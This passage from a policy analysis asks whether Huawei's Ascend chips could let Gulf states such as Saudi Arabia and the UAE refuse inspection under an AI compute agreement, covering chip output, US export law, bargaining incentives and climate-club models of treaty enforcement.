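A Gulf state that refused inspection of its AI computing would turn first to Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. India similarly turned to France for fuel for its Tarapur nuclear plant. AMD and Qualcomm could not supply the state instead, because their chips need the same American approvals as Nvidia's (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026).

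At the end of 2026 Huawei could not replace Nvidia at the scale the Gulf governments plan. It produces a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia does, and Chinese customers want more chips than it can make. It could still supply a cluster of a few thousand chips, which would bring in little money but could be large enough to concern an inspector.

### How many chips Huawei makes

In the most detailed recent estimate, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, against 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, its output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

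A single Gulf order can exceed that output. On 23 November 2026 Washington announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies own in Qatar, and the rest are for Qai. If they are all GB300s, each has about 3.4 times the processing performance of an H100 (54,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP), so the approval covers about a million H100-equivalents.

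Epoch built its estimate from the supply of memory, which it considers the tightest limit on Huawei. The scarce kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Huawei's 2026 chips get their memory from several places:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
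| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy openly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

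According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies. So 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch's later number.

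Much of the gap comes from a change of design. The 950's dies measure about 400 mm² each and the 910C's about 665 mm², so the same silicon now makes more chips. Epoch's 1.5 million chips need only about a third more silicon than 1.6 million of the larger dies. The figures also differ in date. Bloomberg's sources described a plan for the following year, while Epoch could draw on reports from 2026. Epoch's estimate is not fully independent of Huawei's own targets, however, because half of the total, 750,000 units of the 950PR, is a reported shipping plan.

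Manufacturing capacity limits output less than memory does. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck by the end of that year. It estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 45,000 wafers a month by then and 80,000 in 2027, while Ascend production would need at most 20,000. But Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. A Gulf government that lost its Nvidia supply would have to wait about that long for newly started Ascends, unless Huawei diverted finished ones from Chinese customers.

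Epoch expects Huawei to gain little on Nvidia over the next two years. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This estimate is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that don't use the scarce type of memory. But closing the gap would take an implausible amount of smuggling. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as China could make for it in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

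### How much stays in China

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan to expand abroad in a "fully-fledged way". According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, he added that Huawei supplied limited volumes to some countries where demand was especially strong, but did not name them.

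The 950DT, which Gulf buyers would probably want most, is especially scarce. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. By Epoch's estimate, that is half of the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components were in short supply.

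### Chip against chip and cluster against cluster

Nvidia's B300 is the Blackwell processor inside the GB300 systems that Washington authorised for G42 and Humain. The two versions of the Ascend 950 share a processor design but use different memory.

| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 13,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
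| H100-equivalents | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | About 280 GB | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB a second | 4 TB a second | 1.6 TB a second |
| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 (Epoch's assumption) | Not known |

Huawei's 950DT has only about 15% of the B300's arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Training a model needs both. Writing an answer to a user depends mostly on bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new word or so. Reading a long question depends more on arithmetic, and Huawei designed the 950PR for that job. Epoch expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to carry 96 GB of memory instead of the 144 GB in the table, which would make them even less suited to large models.

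Huawei makes up part of the difference by joining more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the older 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 Blackwells in one rack. On paper, the Huawei system has about 300 H100-equivalents and the Nvidia rack about 245. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips for about a quarter more computing power, along with many more cables and optical parts that can fail.

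Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, is to connect 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, which together have about the computing power of 4,100 H100s, or 17 Nvidia racks. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but Huawei cannot do that with thousands of chips. Data between distant chips has to cross shared links, which may become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows a real training run.

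Software widens the gap, because developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on American chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. Xu expects many of them to start training on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, and their work should improve the software.

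A Gulf operator is in a weaker position than DeepSeek. It has fewer engineers who could adapt models to unfamiliar hardware, and it plans to rent much of its capacity to foreign customers whose software runs on Nvidia. An Ascend data centre in Riyadh could serve Saudi ministries, and perhaps Chinese companies, but it would attract few of the American tenants that both Gulf states have planned their sites around.

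### Whether cheap energy makes up for weaker chips

In a separate 2025 study, SemiAnalysis estimated that the CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much as an Nvidia rack of the time, for about 1.7 times the computing power. Each calculation therefore takes more than twice as much electricity. The Gulf seems well suited to such a system, because power there is cheap and Saudi planners have arranged far more of it than they have chips to use.

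Electricity is too small a part of the cost for this to help much with training. Suppose that a large Gulf customer pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier, one B300 would use this much electricity over four years:

2.3 kW × 35,040 hours × $0.05 = about $4,000

The chip itself costs $40,000. To match its arithmetic speed, a buyer would need 6.75 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which would cost $135,000 at the price Epoch assumes. Even if electricity were free, Huawei's hardware would be more than three times as expensive for the same work.

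For work that depends on memory bandwidth, however, two 950DTs match one B300 and cost the same, $40,000. The choice then depends on running costs, and a low electricity price helps the less efficient chip. Answering users' requests is work of this kind and a large part of what Gulf companies want to sell. But if Epoch's $20,000 is the price before Huawei's 60% increase, the pair would now cost $64,000, and Nvidia would regain the advantage.

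Cheap energy also cannot make up for chips that Huawei has not produced. Huawei's CloudMatrix system draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip before cooling. Allowing for cooling, Humain would need about a million chips to fill its 2027 target of 1.7 GW with these systems, or two thirds of the company's output for 2026.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

Malaysia gave the first sign of foreign interest. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, its deputy communications minister, announced that the country would run Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. The trade ministry called the project a private company's initiative, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

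Later in 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei offered only its second-best model because it was making too few of its best, the 910C. None of these offers is known to have led to a sale. The chips were about 0.25% of Huawei's output that year, and a Gulf company that accepted them would have put its applications for tens of thousands of Nvidia chips at risk.

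Huawei made a better offer to Egypt in August 2026. It bid to build data centres for the government within 12 months, with 1,408 chips from the 950 series to train models and 600 more, either 950-series or the older 910B, to run them. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade as Cairo gets caught* (2026) also reported the bid, putting the total at more than 2,000 chips. Stan estimates the chips would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors.

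Washington took even this small order seriously. The State Department began to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi's visit to Cairo on 1 September. Xi and President Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI, but *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) suggests that Egypt chose the American offer. A Huawei bid may be more useful to a government in Cairo or Riyadh as a way to get a better American offer than as a source of chips.

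Malaysia then returned to the idea, and in September 2026 it was seriously considering the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Nobody had signed anything, and the number of chips was unclear. A deal would make Malaysia the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. BIS added the country to its list of licence destinations in November, which makes it easier for Washington to respond.

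Stan wrote in August that nobody had confirmed any exports of Ascend chips. This is hard to reconcile with Xu's remark about limited sales abroad. Either Huawei has made small, undisclosed sales, or Xu was counting other equipment.

Huawei could install Ascend chips in its own data centre in Saudi Arabia and rent them out instead of selling them, though no public report shows that it has done so. It has run a cloud region there since September 2023, and Chinese technology companies have expanded their presence in the kingdom, according to Warner's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). A full-scope compute condition would therefore have to cover data centres that foreign companies own on the buyer's territory.

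### The American rule on using Ascend chips

The United States claims that using an Ascend chip may break American law wherever the user is. BIS took this position on 13 May 2025, the day it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Its first announcement said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon softened the wording to a warning about risk, but it kept the legal reasoning.

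Huawei has been on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign companies, since 2019. A factory that uses American tools or software needs an American licence to make advanced chips for Huawei, even in China. BIS presumes that nobody had such a licence for the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D, so it treats the chips as likely products of a violation. General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations then bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it difficult for buyers to claim they did not know.

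The presumption is well founded for the 910C. Huawei obtained many of the chip's dies from TSMC through a shell company, according to Epoch, and a teardown found Korean memory inside. The 950 is not on the 2025 list. The same reasoning probably applies to it, because SMIC makes it with partly American equipment, but BIS would have to show more about where the parts came from.

It is uncertain whether Washington could enforce the rule against a foreign government. It would be punishing a sale between two other countries, and no government has yet tested the rule by buying openly. China's commerce ministry also warned in May 2025 that anyone who helps carry out the American measures could be breaking Chinese law. That threat would put pressure on Gulf companies with business in China, such as banks or oil exporters.

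A Gulf buyer of Ascends would risk a fine, but losing its American supply would do it far more harm. The Saudi licence is revocable, and June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, says it "may be ephemeral". BIS could remove G42 from the approved-entity list or let its status lapse in April 2027. If Humain bought Ascends, it would also break its promise not to buy Huawei equipment. Washington could withhold the next delivery without winning a case under General Prohibition 10.

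Buying from Huawei would be a poor trade even for a buyer that doubted Washington's resolve. If Humain bought 10,000 Ascend 950s, it would gain about 5,000 H100-equivalents, the same as 1,500 GB300s. In return, it would risk losing the 35,000 GB300s it already has permission to buy, and any later approvals.

The rule would complicate a treaty, however. A full-scope compute condition would require the buyer to declare its Ascends, which under the 2025 guidance could amount to admitting a violation of American law. A government with a few thousand Ascends would have reason to hide the chips that inspectors most need to see. Washington would have to either promise not to punish buyers for the chips they declare or license those chips. China would presumably ask for that anyway before it agreed to hold Huawei to any common condition.

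### How much of Humain's need Huawei could fill

Humain says it needs 400,000 chips over four years. If all were GB300s, they would provide 1.36 million H100-equivalents. A rough estimate of how much of this Huawei could supply depends on assumptions about its output from 2027 to 2030 and how much of that output it would send to a single Saudi customer.

In the low case, Huawei relies on Chinese HBM. It makes 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, which is a guess, and 1 million a year from 2028, which is Epoch's figure for 2028 with no growth afterward. It sends Humain 0.13% of its output, the same share of its 2026 production that it offered Egypt.

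In the high case, Huawei's output doubles every year from the 2026 level and reaches 14 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch estimates 12 to 18 million for that year, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Humain gets 2% of the total. In 2026, 2% of output would have been 30,000 chips, about fifteen times the Egyptian bid and a fifth of DeepSeek's planned purchase.

| | Low case | High case |
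|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, 2027 to 2030 (H100-equivalents) | 3.5 million | 26 million |
| Share sent to Humain | 0.13% | 2% |
| Delivered by the end of 2028 | 2,000 | 106,000 |
| Part of Humain's need for those two years | 0.3% | 15% |
| Delivered by the end of 2030 | 4,700 | 530,000 |
| Part of the whole need | 0.3% | 39% |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many chips Huawei would spare. More than half of the chips in the high case would arrive in 2030, too late for a government that loses its Nvidia supply in 2027. The high case also overstates Huawei's share, since by then Humain would be buying newer chips. If half of the 400,000 were Rubin chips, at about 8.8 H100-equivalents each, Humain's need would rise to 2.4 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share would fall to 22%.

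The Huawei supply in the table is too small to replace the business that a Gulf state would lose by refusing inspection, but it could be large enough for a forbidden training run if the treaty's limit were low. In the low case, the 4,700 H100-equivalents would need about 20 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, on the assumptions used earlier, but only six days to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. In the high case, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than a month by the end of 2028.

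### What would change the estimate

Better Ascend chips would add less computing power than Huawei's plans suggest. Huawei has moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027. The chip is twice as fast as the 950DT but also uses twice as much memory, 288 GB. While HBM is the bottleneck, the same memory supply yields half as many of the new chips and no more computing power in total. Output would rise if China made more HBM, the United States loosened its policy on memory exports, or Huawei turned to designs like the 950PR that don't use HBM.

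Chinese state subsidy could remove the price disadvantage. The Straits Times describes a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. For training, a 950DT would have to sell for about $6,000 to match the B300 on arithmetic per dollar, so the subsidy would be about $14,000 a chip. Meeting Humain's whole need this way would take 2.7 million chips and about $38 billion in subsidy. Beijing could find the money, but the chips amount to nearly two years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. Putting foreign customers ahead of Chinese ones would matter more than a subsidy. In the high case, Huawei could meet almost all of Humain's need by 2030 if it sent Humain 5% of its output. In 2026 the same 5% would have met about an eighth of one year's need, and Chinese AI companies would have gone without those chips.

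American sales to China could have a similar effect. The H200, which Washington licenses for China, has about the same processing power as an H100, so each one could replace two Ascend 950s. If Chinese companies bought 100,000 H200s instead of domestic chips, Huawei could sell up to 200,000 Ascends to other customers, far more than it has ever offered abroad. That would give the Gulf states a better alternative to accepting Washington's terms.

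Purchases on that scale look unlikely for now. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero, and Xu wants China to become wholly self-sufficient in chips. Larger H200 sales would also slow improvements to Huawei's software, which gets better when Chinese developers have to make their models run on Ascends. Such sales would free Huawei chips for export in the short run, but over several years they could make those chips less attractive to foreign buyers.

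## Why Gulf governments would join or hold out

Huawei could replace only a small part of the chips that a Gulf state would lose by refusing inspection. Refusing might still make sense, because a government that says no this year can say yes next year, perhaps on better terms. Joining an AI compute agreement now, and accepting verification, is the better choice if

V + R − C > O + W

- V is what the supplied chips are worth to the state after it has paid for them. It includes profit from customers and any benefit to the economy or to security.
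- R is a reward for joining, such as better export status.
- C is the cost of inspection, which includes lost secrecy, less freedom in using the chips, and the political price of admitting foreign inspectors.
- O is the outside option, mainly Huawei chips.
- W is what the state expects to gain by waiting. It equals the chance of a better offer multiplied by how much more that offer would be worth than the outside option.

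The chips a state already owns count on neither side, because it keeps them whatever it decides.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A state looks four years ahead and counts in billions of dollars. Supplied chips are worth 6 a year to it, inspection costs it 2 a year, and joining brings a single reward of 2. Huawei chips would be worth 1 a year. Joining now is therefore worth:

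24 + 2 − 8 = 18

If the state refuses, it has only Huawei chips for the first year. It sees an even chance that suppliers will then come back with softer terms that halve the cost of inspection and double the reward. Otherwise it stays outside for the whole period. Over the last three years the softer deal would be worth 18 + 4 − 3 = 19, which is 16 more than Huawei's chips would be worth in those years. Holding out is then worth:

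4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12

The state joins. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Joining now | Holding out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | Join |
| Huawei chips are worth three times as much | 18 | 17 | Join |
| Suppliers keep delivering during the first year | 18 | 17 | Join |
| The chance of softer terms is 90% | 18 | 18.4 | Hold out |
| Inspection costs twice as much | 10 | 10.5 | Hold out |
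| Supplied chips are worth half as much | 6 | 7.5 | Hold out |

Doubling the cost of inspection reverses the answer, but tripling the value of Huawei's chips does not, partly because a state with a good alternative gains less from a later deal. Deliveries during negotiations matter more than the third line suggests. If suppliers stop shipping, the state needs to be about 88% sure of softer terms for waiting to be the better choice, compared with 56% if they keep shipping.

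### Income, customers and protection

Gulf governments want AI computing because they expect to sell it when oil brings in less. One early customer is Luma AI, a Californian video company. After the United States approved the first 35,000 chips for the Saudi company Humain, Amit Jain, who runs Luma, told Semafor that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone". Luma planned to start using Saudi computing within weeks. This is weak evidence of demand, since Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma. But Jain's remark suggests that customers follow US licensing decisions, so a threat to stop chip deliveries could drive them away before any delivery stopped.

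Lenders also have reason to watch whether Humain gets its chips. The 400,000 chips that Humain says it needs would cost about $16 billion at $40,000 each. EnterpriseAM reports that Aramco paid $2.6 billion for its 49% of Humain, which values the whole company at about $5.3 billion if that sum bought only shares. Humain therefore plans to sign customers first and borrow against their contracts, which lenders will accept as security only if they believe the chips will arrive. So far the money has come largely from the state, including up to $667 million in financing from the National Infrastructure Fund, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that Humain may be struggling to attract private investors. State owners can also bear losses for longer than private ones, which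 would make it easier for Riyadh to hold out.

The UAE has tied part of its income to American AI companies. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), MGX has backed OpenAI and xAI and co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York State from 18 to 60 MW. A dispute with Washington over inspection could put these assets at risk along with the chips in Abu Dhabi.

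Defence may matter more than any of this income. *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs) quotes the Commerce Department saying the UAE got better export status "in recognition of" its military support, including in the war with Iran. Washington rewarded the UAE's military help with access to chips, and it could as easily make its own military help to a Gulf government depend on how that government behaves over chips.

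Saudi Arabia is also vulnerable to attack. On 10 October 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300, as The National reported, and the kingdom postponed its annual investment conference. While it is under attack, the Saudi government will hesitate to refuse inspection terms set by the United States, which supplies its air defences.

The United States depends on the Gulf states too, because the war has made its bases there more important. Hdeel Abdelhady, a Washington export-control lawyer quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), says outsiders do not know how the agreements between the United States and the UAE are linked. Nobody outside the two governments can therefore say how much US protection the UAE would lose by refusing inspection.

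The war may also make the chips less valuable. Amazon said in September 2026 that it could not restore data held only in one of its damaged Emirati zones. But construction has continued. The Middle East has about 1 GW of data centres and another 2.2 GW under construction, according to property-market figures cited by EnterpriseAM.

### What inspection would cost

The cost of inspection is a minor consideration for Gulf governments. Security consultants say that advanced protection already accounts for up to 5% of a Gulf data centre's construction costs, and cameras and visiting inspectors would probably add less than that.

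Any loss of secrecy would cost more, because G42 sells secrecy. The company offers foreign governments "sovereign AI", in which they run their work on G42's computers but keep the legal and political control they would have over their own machines. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer, since American law lets police with a warrant reach data that American companies hold abroad. Treaty inspectors who count chips and check cables would have no such power, but G42 would still have to persuade a ministry in Africa or the Middle East that inspectors in the building could not read its files.

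The Emiratis have also explored "digital embassies", in which a state keeps servers in another country under its own law and the host agrees not to inspect them. Estonia has kept copies of its main databases in Luxembourg on such terms since 2019. A government that asks hosts abroad for this promise is likely to want similar protection for state computing at home. It might accept a count of the chips in a ministry's data center but refuse any check on what they do.

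The UAE, however, may already have given up much of the secrecy around its data centres. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". Combs quotes him as saying that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. Neither side has explained how it works or whether it is running. If it does what Helberg described, inspection would add a second observer, and the main new risk for the UAE would be what Beijing or an international staff might learn.

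### G42's earlier concessions

G42 has already given up a supplier to get chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft's investment and the assurances to the two governments followed in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. June Park, the political economist EnterpriseAM interviewed, says G42 divested from Huawei and from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The evidence that G42 removed the equipment comes from statements like these, and no published audit appears to confirm it.

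The reward was large but slow to arrive. Combs reports that the UAE received its first shipment of the Nvidia chips it had been seeking in June 2026, two and a half years after Xiao's announcement. By then G42 could no longer easily turn to Huawei as an alternative. Washington's demands also grew, from matching investment to the July clause on becoming a US company. Abu Dhabi has reason to fear that more demands would follow inspection, and that fear counts against joining.

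The same clause could also make inspection look like a smaller concession. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. A sale would end the idea that a company from outside the United States and China could compete in advanced AI, while inspection would leave the Emirati owners in place. Abu Dhabi would probably see it as an improvement if Washington dropped the demand for American ownership and offered to extend G42's approval after April 2027 in return for accepting verification.

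Accepting a condition that only Washington demanded would move a Gulf government closer to the United States and make it harder to stay neutral. Abu Dhabi's large state funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China, and Huawei runs a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. If Beijing had agreed to the same condition, a Gulf government could accept it without taking sides. But China would then probably take part in the inspections, so the government would have to give up more secrecy.

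### Whether waiting has paid

Qatar's chip approval in November 2026 was larger than those for the UAE and Saudi Arabia a year earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal, but its patience explains little of the difference. By then Washington was more generous to everyone and had already freed the UAE's G42 from licences. Qai, Qatar's state company, will get only about a third of the chips, though that is still nearly three times the number first approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain.

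Doing nothing also turned out to be the better response to the Diffusion Rule. A Gulf company that hurried to meet its security standards in early 2025 would have spent money complying with a rule that BIS never enforced. *BIS upgrades UAE export control status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. The terms softened because the American government changed its policy, without any buyer negotiating for it.

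American policy could also become stricter. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether a $500 million Emirati deal for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that any Congress would fully reverse cooperation, because American cloud companies now also depend on the Gulf. Even so, the outcome for a government that waits depends as much on American politics as on its own bargaining.

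The UAE, by contrast, agreed its framework with Washington six months before Saudi Arabia signed its AI partnership, and it now has far better access. Park thinks defence ties and export-control cooperation explain more of the gap than timing does. None of these cases involved inspection under a treaty. They show only that American terms have changed a great deal in two years, mostly in the buyers' favour, which alone would encourage a government to wait.

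### The UAE and Saudi Arabia compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | No licence for listed recipients, with G42's approval due to end in April 2027 | A licence for each purchase |
| Defence status | Major Defense Partner, which only India shares | Major Non-NATO Ally |
| Main foreign partners | OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia, AMD, Cisco |
| Sources of money | State-linked investors that also own stakes in American AI companies | The Public Investment Fund, Aramco and state lenders |
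| Earlier concessions | Removal of Chinese equipment, assurances with Microsoft, shared view of G42's clusters | Promise not to buy from Huawei |
| Reward it would probably want | Lasting approval for G42 under Emirati ownership | The export status the UAE received in July 2026 |

The UAE would probably find inspection easier to accept, because it has gone further in opening its systems to Washington. It cooperates with the American export control officer posted there, and Park says it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia's Humain does anything comparable. But the UAE also has bargaining power. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and want it to keep receiving chips, and Emirati money supports American AI companies whose share prices matter to the White House. After April 2027, the UAE's position will depend on whether G42's approval remains in force. If BIS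 extends it without conditions, the UAE will already have most of what a treaty could offer.

Saudi Arabia has more to gain from a bargain, because almost all of its planned computing is unbuilt and its licences can lapse or be revoked. Its suppliers are somewhat more varied. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD processors with Cisco networking now serve Humain's customers. That protects Humain against trouble at one company, which became a real concern in November 2026 when Nvidia's chief executive resigned and then returned. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026) describes the region as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia. Buying from AMD does not, however, protect Humain against Washington, which also controls AMD's exports.

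The obvious reward for Saudi Arabia in accepting inspection would be the export status the UAE already has. Hawkins (2026) notes in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the looser curbs put the UAE in the same tier as Japan and South Korea. Saudi Arabia would have to accept more change than the UAE, since outsiders know less about how the Saudi firm Humain checks its customers. Saudi Arabia looks more likely to accept inspection early if this status came with it, and the UAE more likely to hold out for special terms. This judgement relies on public information, and both governments publish little. Saudi views on inspecting state computing are especially hard to know.

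### When exclusion makes joining worthwhile

Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Gulf states would face the same temptation with an AI compute agreement. If the United States and China limited dangerous training, a Gulf state outside the agreement would get most of the extra safety without admitting inspectors.

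In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from all other countries. The table gives his estimates of the effects on the United States, from a model of 15 regions, in billions of dollars a year when climate change costs $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. A minus sign means a loss.

| | Cutting emissions | Less climate damage | Trade | Total |
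|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stays out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Joins, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stays out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by staying out, because it keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the cost. With the tariff, joining is worth $44.1 billion a year more than staying out. No region in the model joined when there was no penalty.

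Nordhaus also found that a club can demand too much. When he set the target carbon price at $100 a ton, most countries preferred to pay a moderate tariff rather than join, and the average price that countries charged for carbon was lower than under a $50 target. For chips, this suggests that a condition built on the MIRI draft's very low training limit would drive away buyers who might accept a higher limit, and that the smaller membership would weaken the penalty.

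The ozone treaty is the best real example of using the threat of a trade ban to get countries to join an agreement. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that other countries believed the threat because a ban would also serve the treaty's members by keeping production from moving to non-members. The members never had to carry it out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite research by Wagner showing that the trade restriction led later countries to join once others had. This strengthens the case that the ban mattered, along with the fund for developing countries.

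Barrett and Dannenberg also work out how many members a club needs before joining pays. For a buyer that has no chip sales of its own to withhold, their formula reduces to:

members needed = value of staying free ÷ loss from each member's refusal to trade

Suppose a Gulf government values staying free of inspection at 3 and loses 1 for each member country that refuses to sell it chips. It is then better off joining once more than three other countries are in. But in the chip trade, a refusal by the United States would cut off nearly all of a Gulf buyer's supply, while a refusal by most other countries would cut off none. The United States alone could therefore be enough to make joining worthwhile, which makes a chip club easier to start than a climate club but also dependent on one government.

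These models fit chip supply badly in other ways. Nordhaus's tariff earns money for the countries that impose it, whereas a supplier that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. A tariff also costs the outsider something every year, but a buyer that has already filled its data centers with chips can run them for years without buying more. Barrett adds that a penalty must fall on members that break the rules as well as on outsiders, since otherwise countries will join to avoid the penalty and then break the rules. A Gulf state could sign the agreement, take delivery of the chips and then turn inspectors away.

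Retaliation is a further difficulty. Nordhaus assumes that governments would change trade law to forbid it, but no law could stop Abu Dhabi from slowing its American investments. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders can retaliate, linking trade to a common goal may fail even if it would benefit everyone, because each country joins only if it expects enough others to join. In their laboratory experiment, some groups let a single player make the link, while others required enough players to vote for it. The groups that voted tried the link less often but succeeded more often, and did better overall. An inspection condition that took effect only once the United States and China had both adopted it would follow the more successful design.

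*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) studies a complete embargo, which is similar to a refusal to sell chips. In its calculations, an embargo could bring every country into a climate agreement, but it could also be unnecessary, ineffective or harmful, depending on how much the countries differed. In some cases where the threat would work, members would not find it worthwhile to carry it out.

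The largest difference from a climate agreement is how much harm the last country outside can do. One small country that ignores a climate agreement adds little to global warming, so the agreement can work without it. If an AI agreement exists to prevent a single dangerous training run, one cluster outside it may be enough to defeat its purpose. Nordhaus warns that his results may not hold where damage rises sharply past some threshold, and AI may be such a case. The last holdout could then demand far more for joining than its size would justify, and its demands would grow as others joined.

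Legitimacy may matter most to Gulf leaders. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do, and he expects blunt trade restrictions to provoke retaliation when they are used to enforce an unfair agreement. Gulf leaders would have grounds to call a rule unfair if the United States and China wrote it for everyone else and kept the largest clusters themselves. The Gulf states would have a stronger reason to accept inspection if American and Chinese data centres faced the same checks.

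### Rivalry between neighbours

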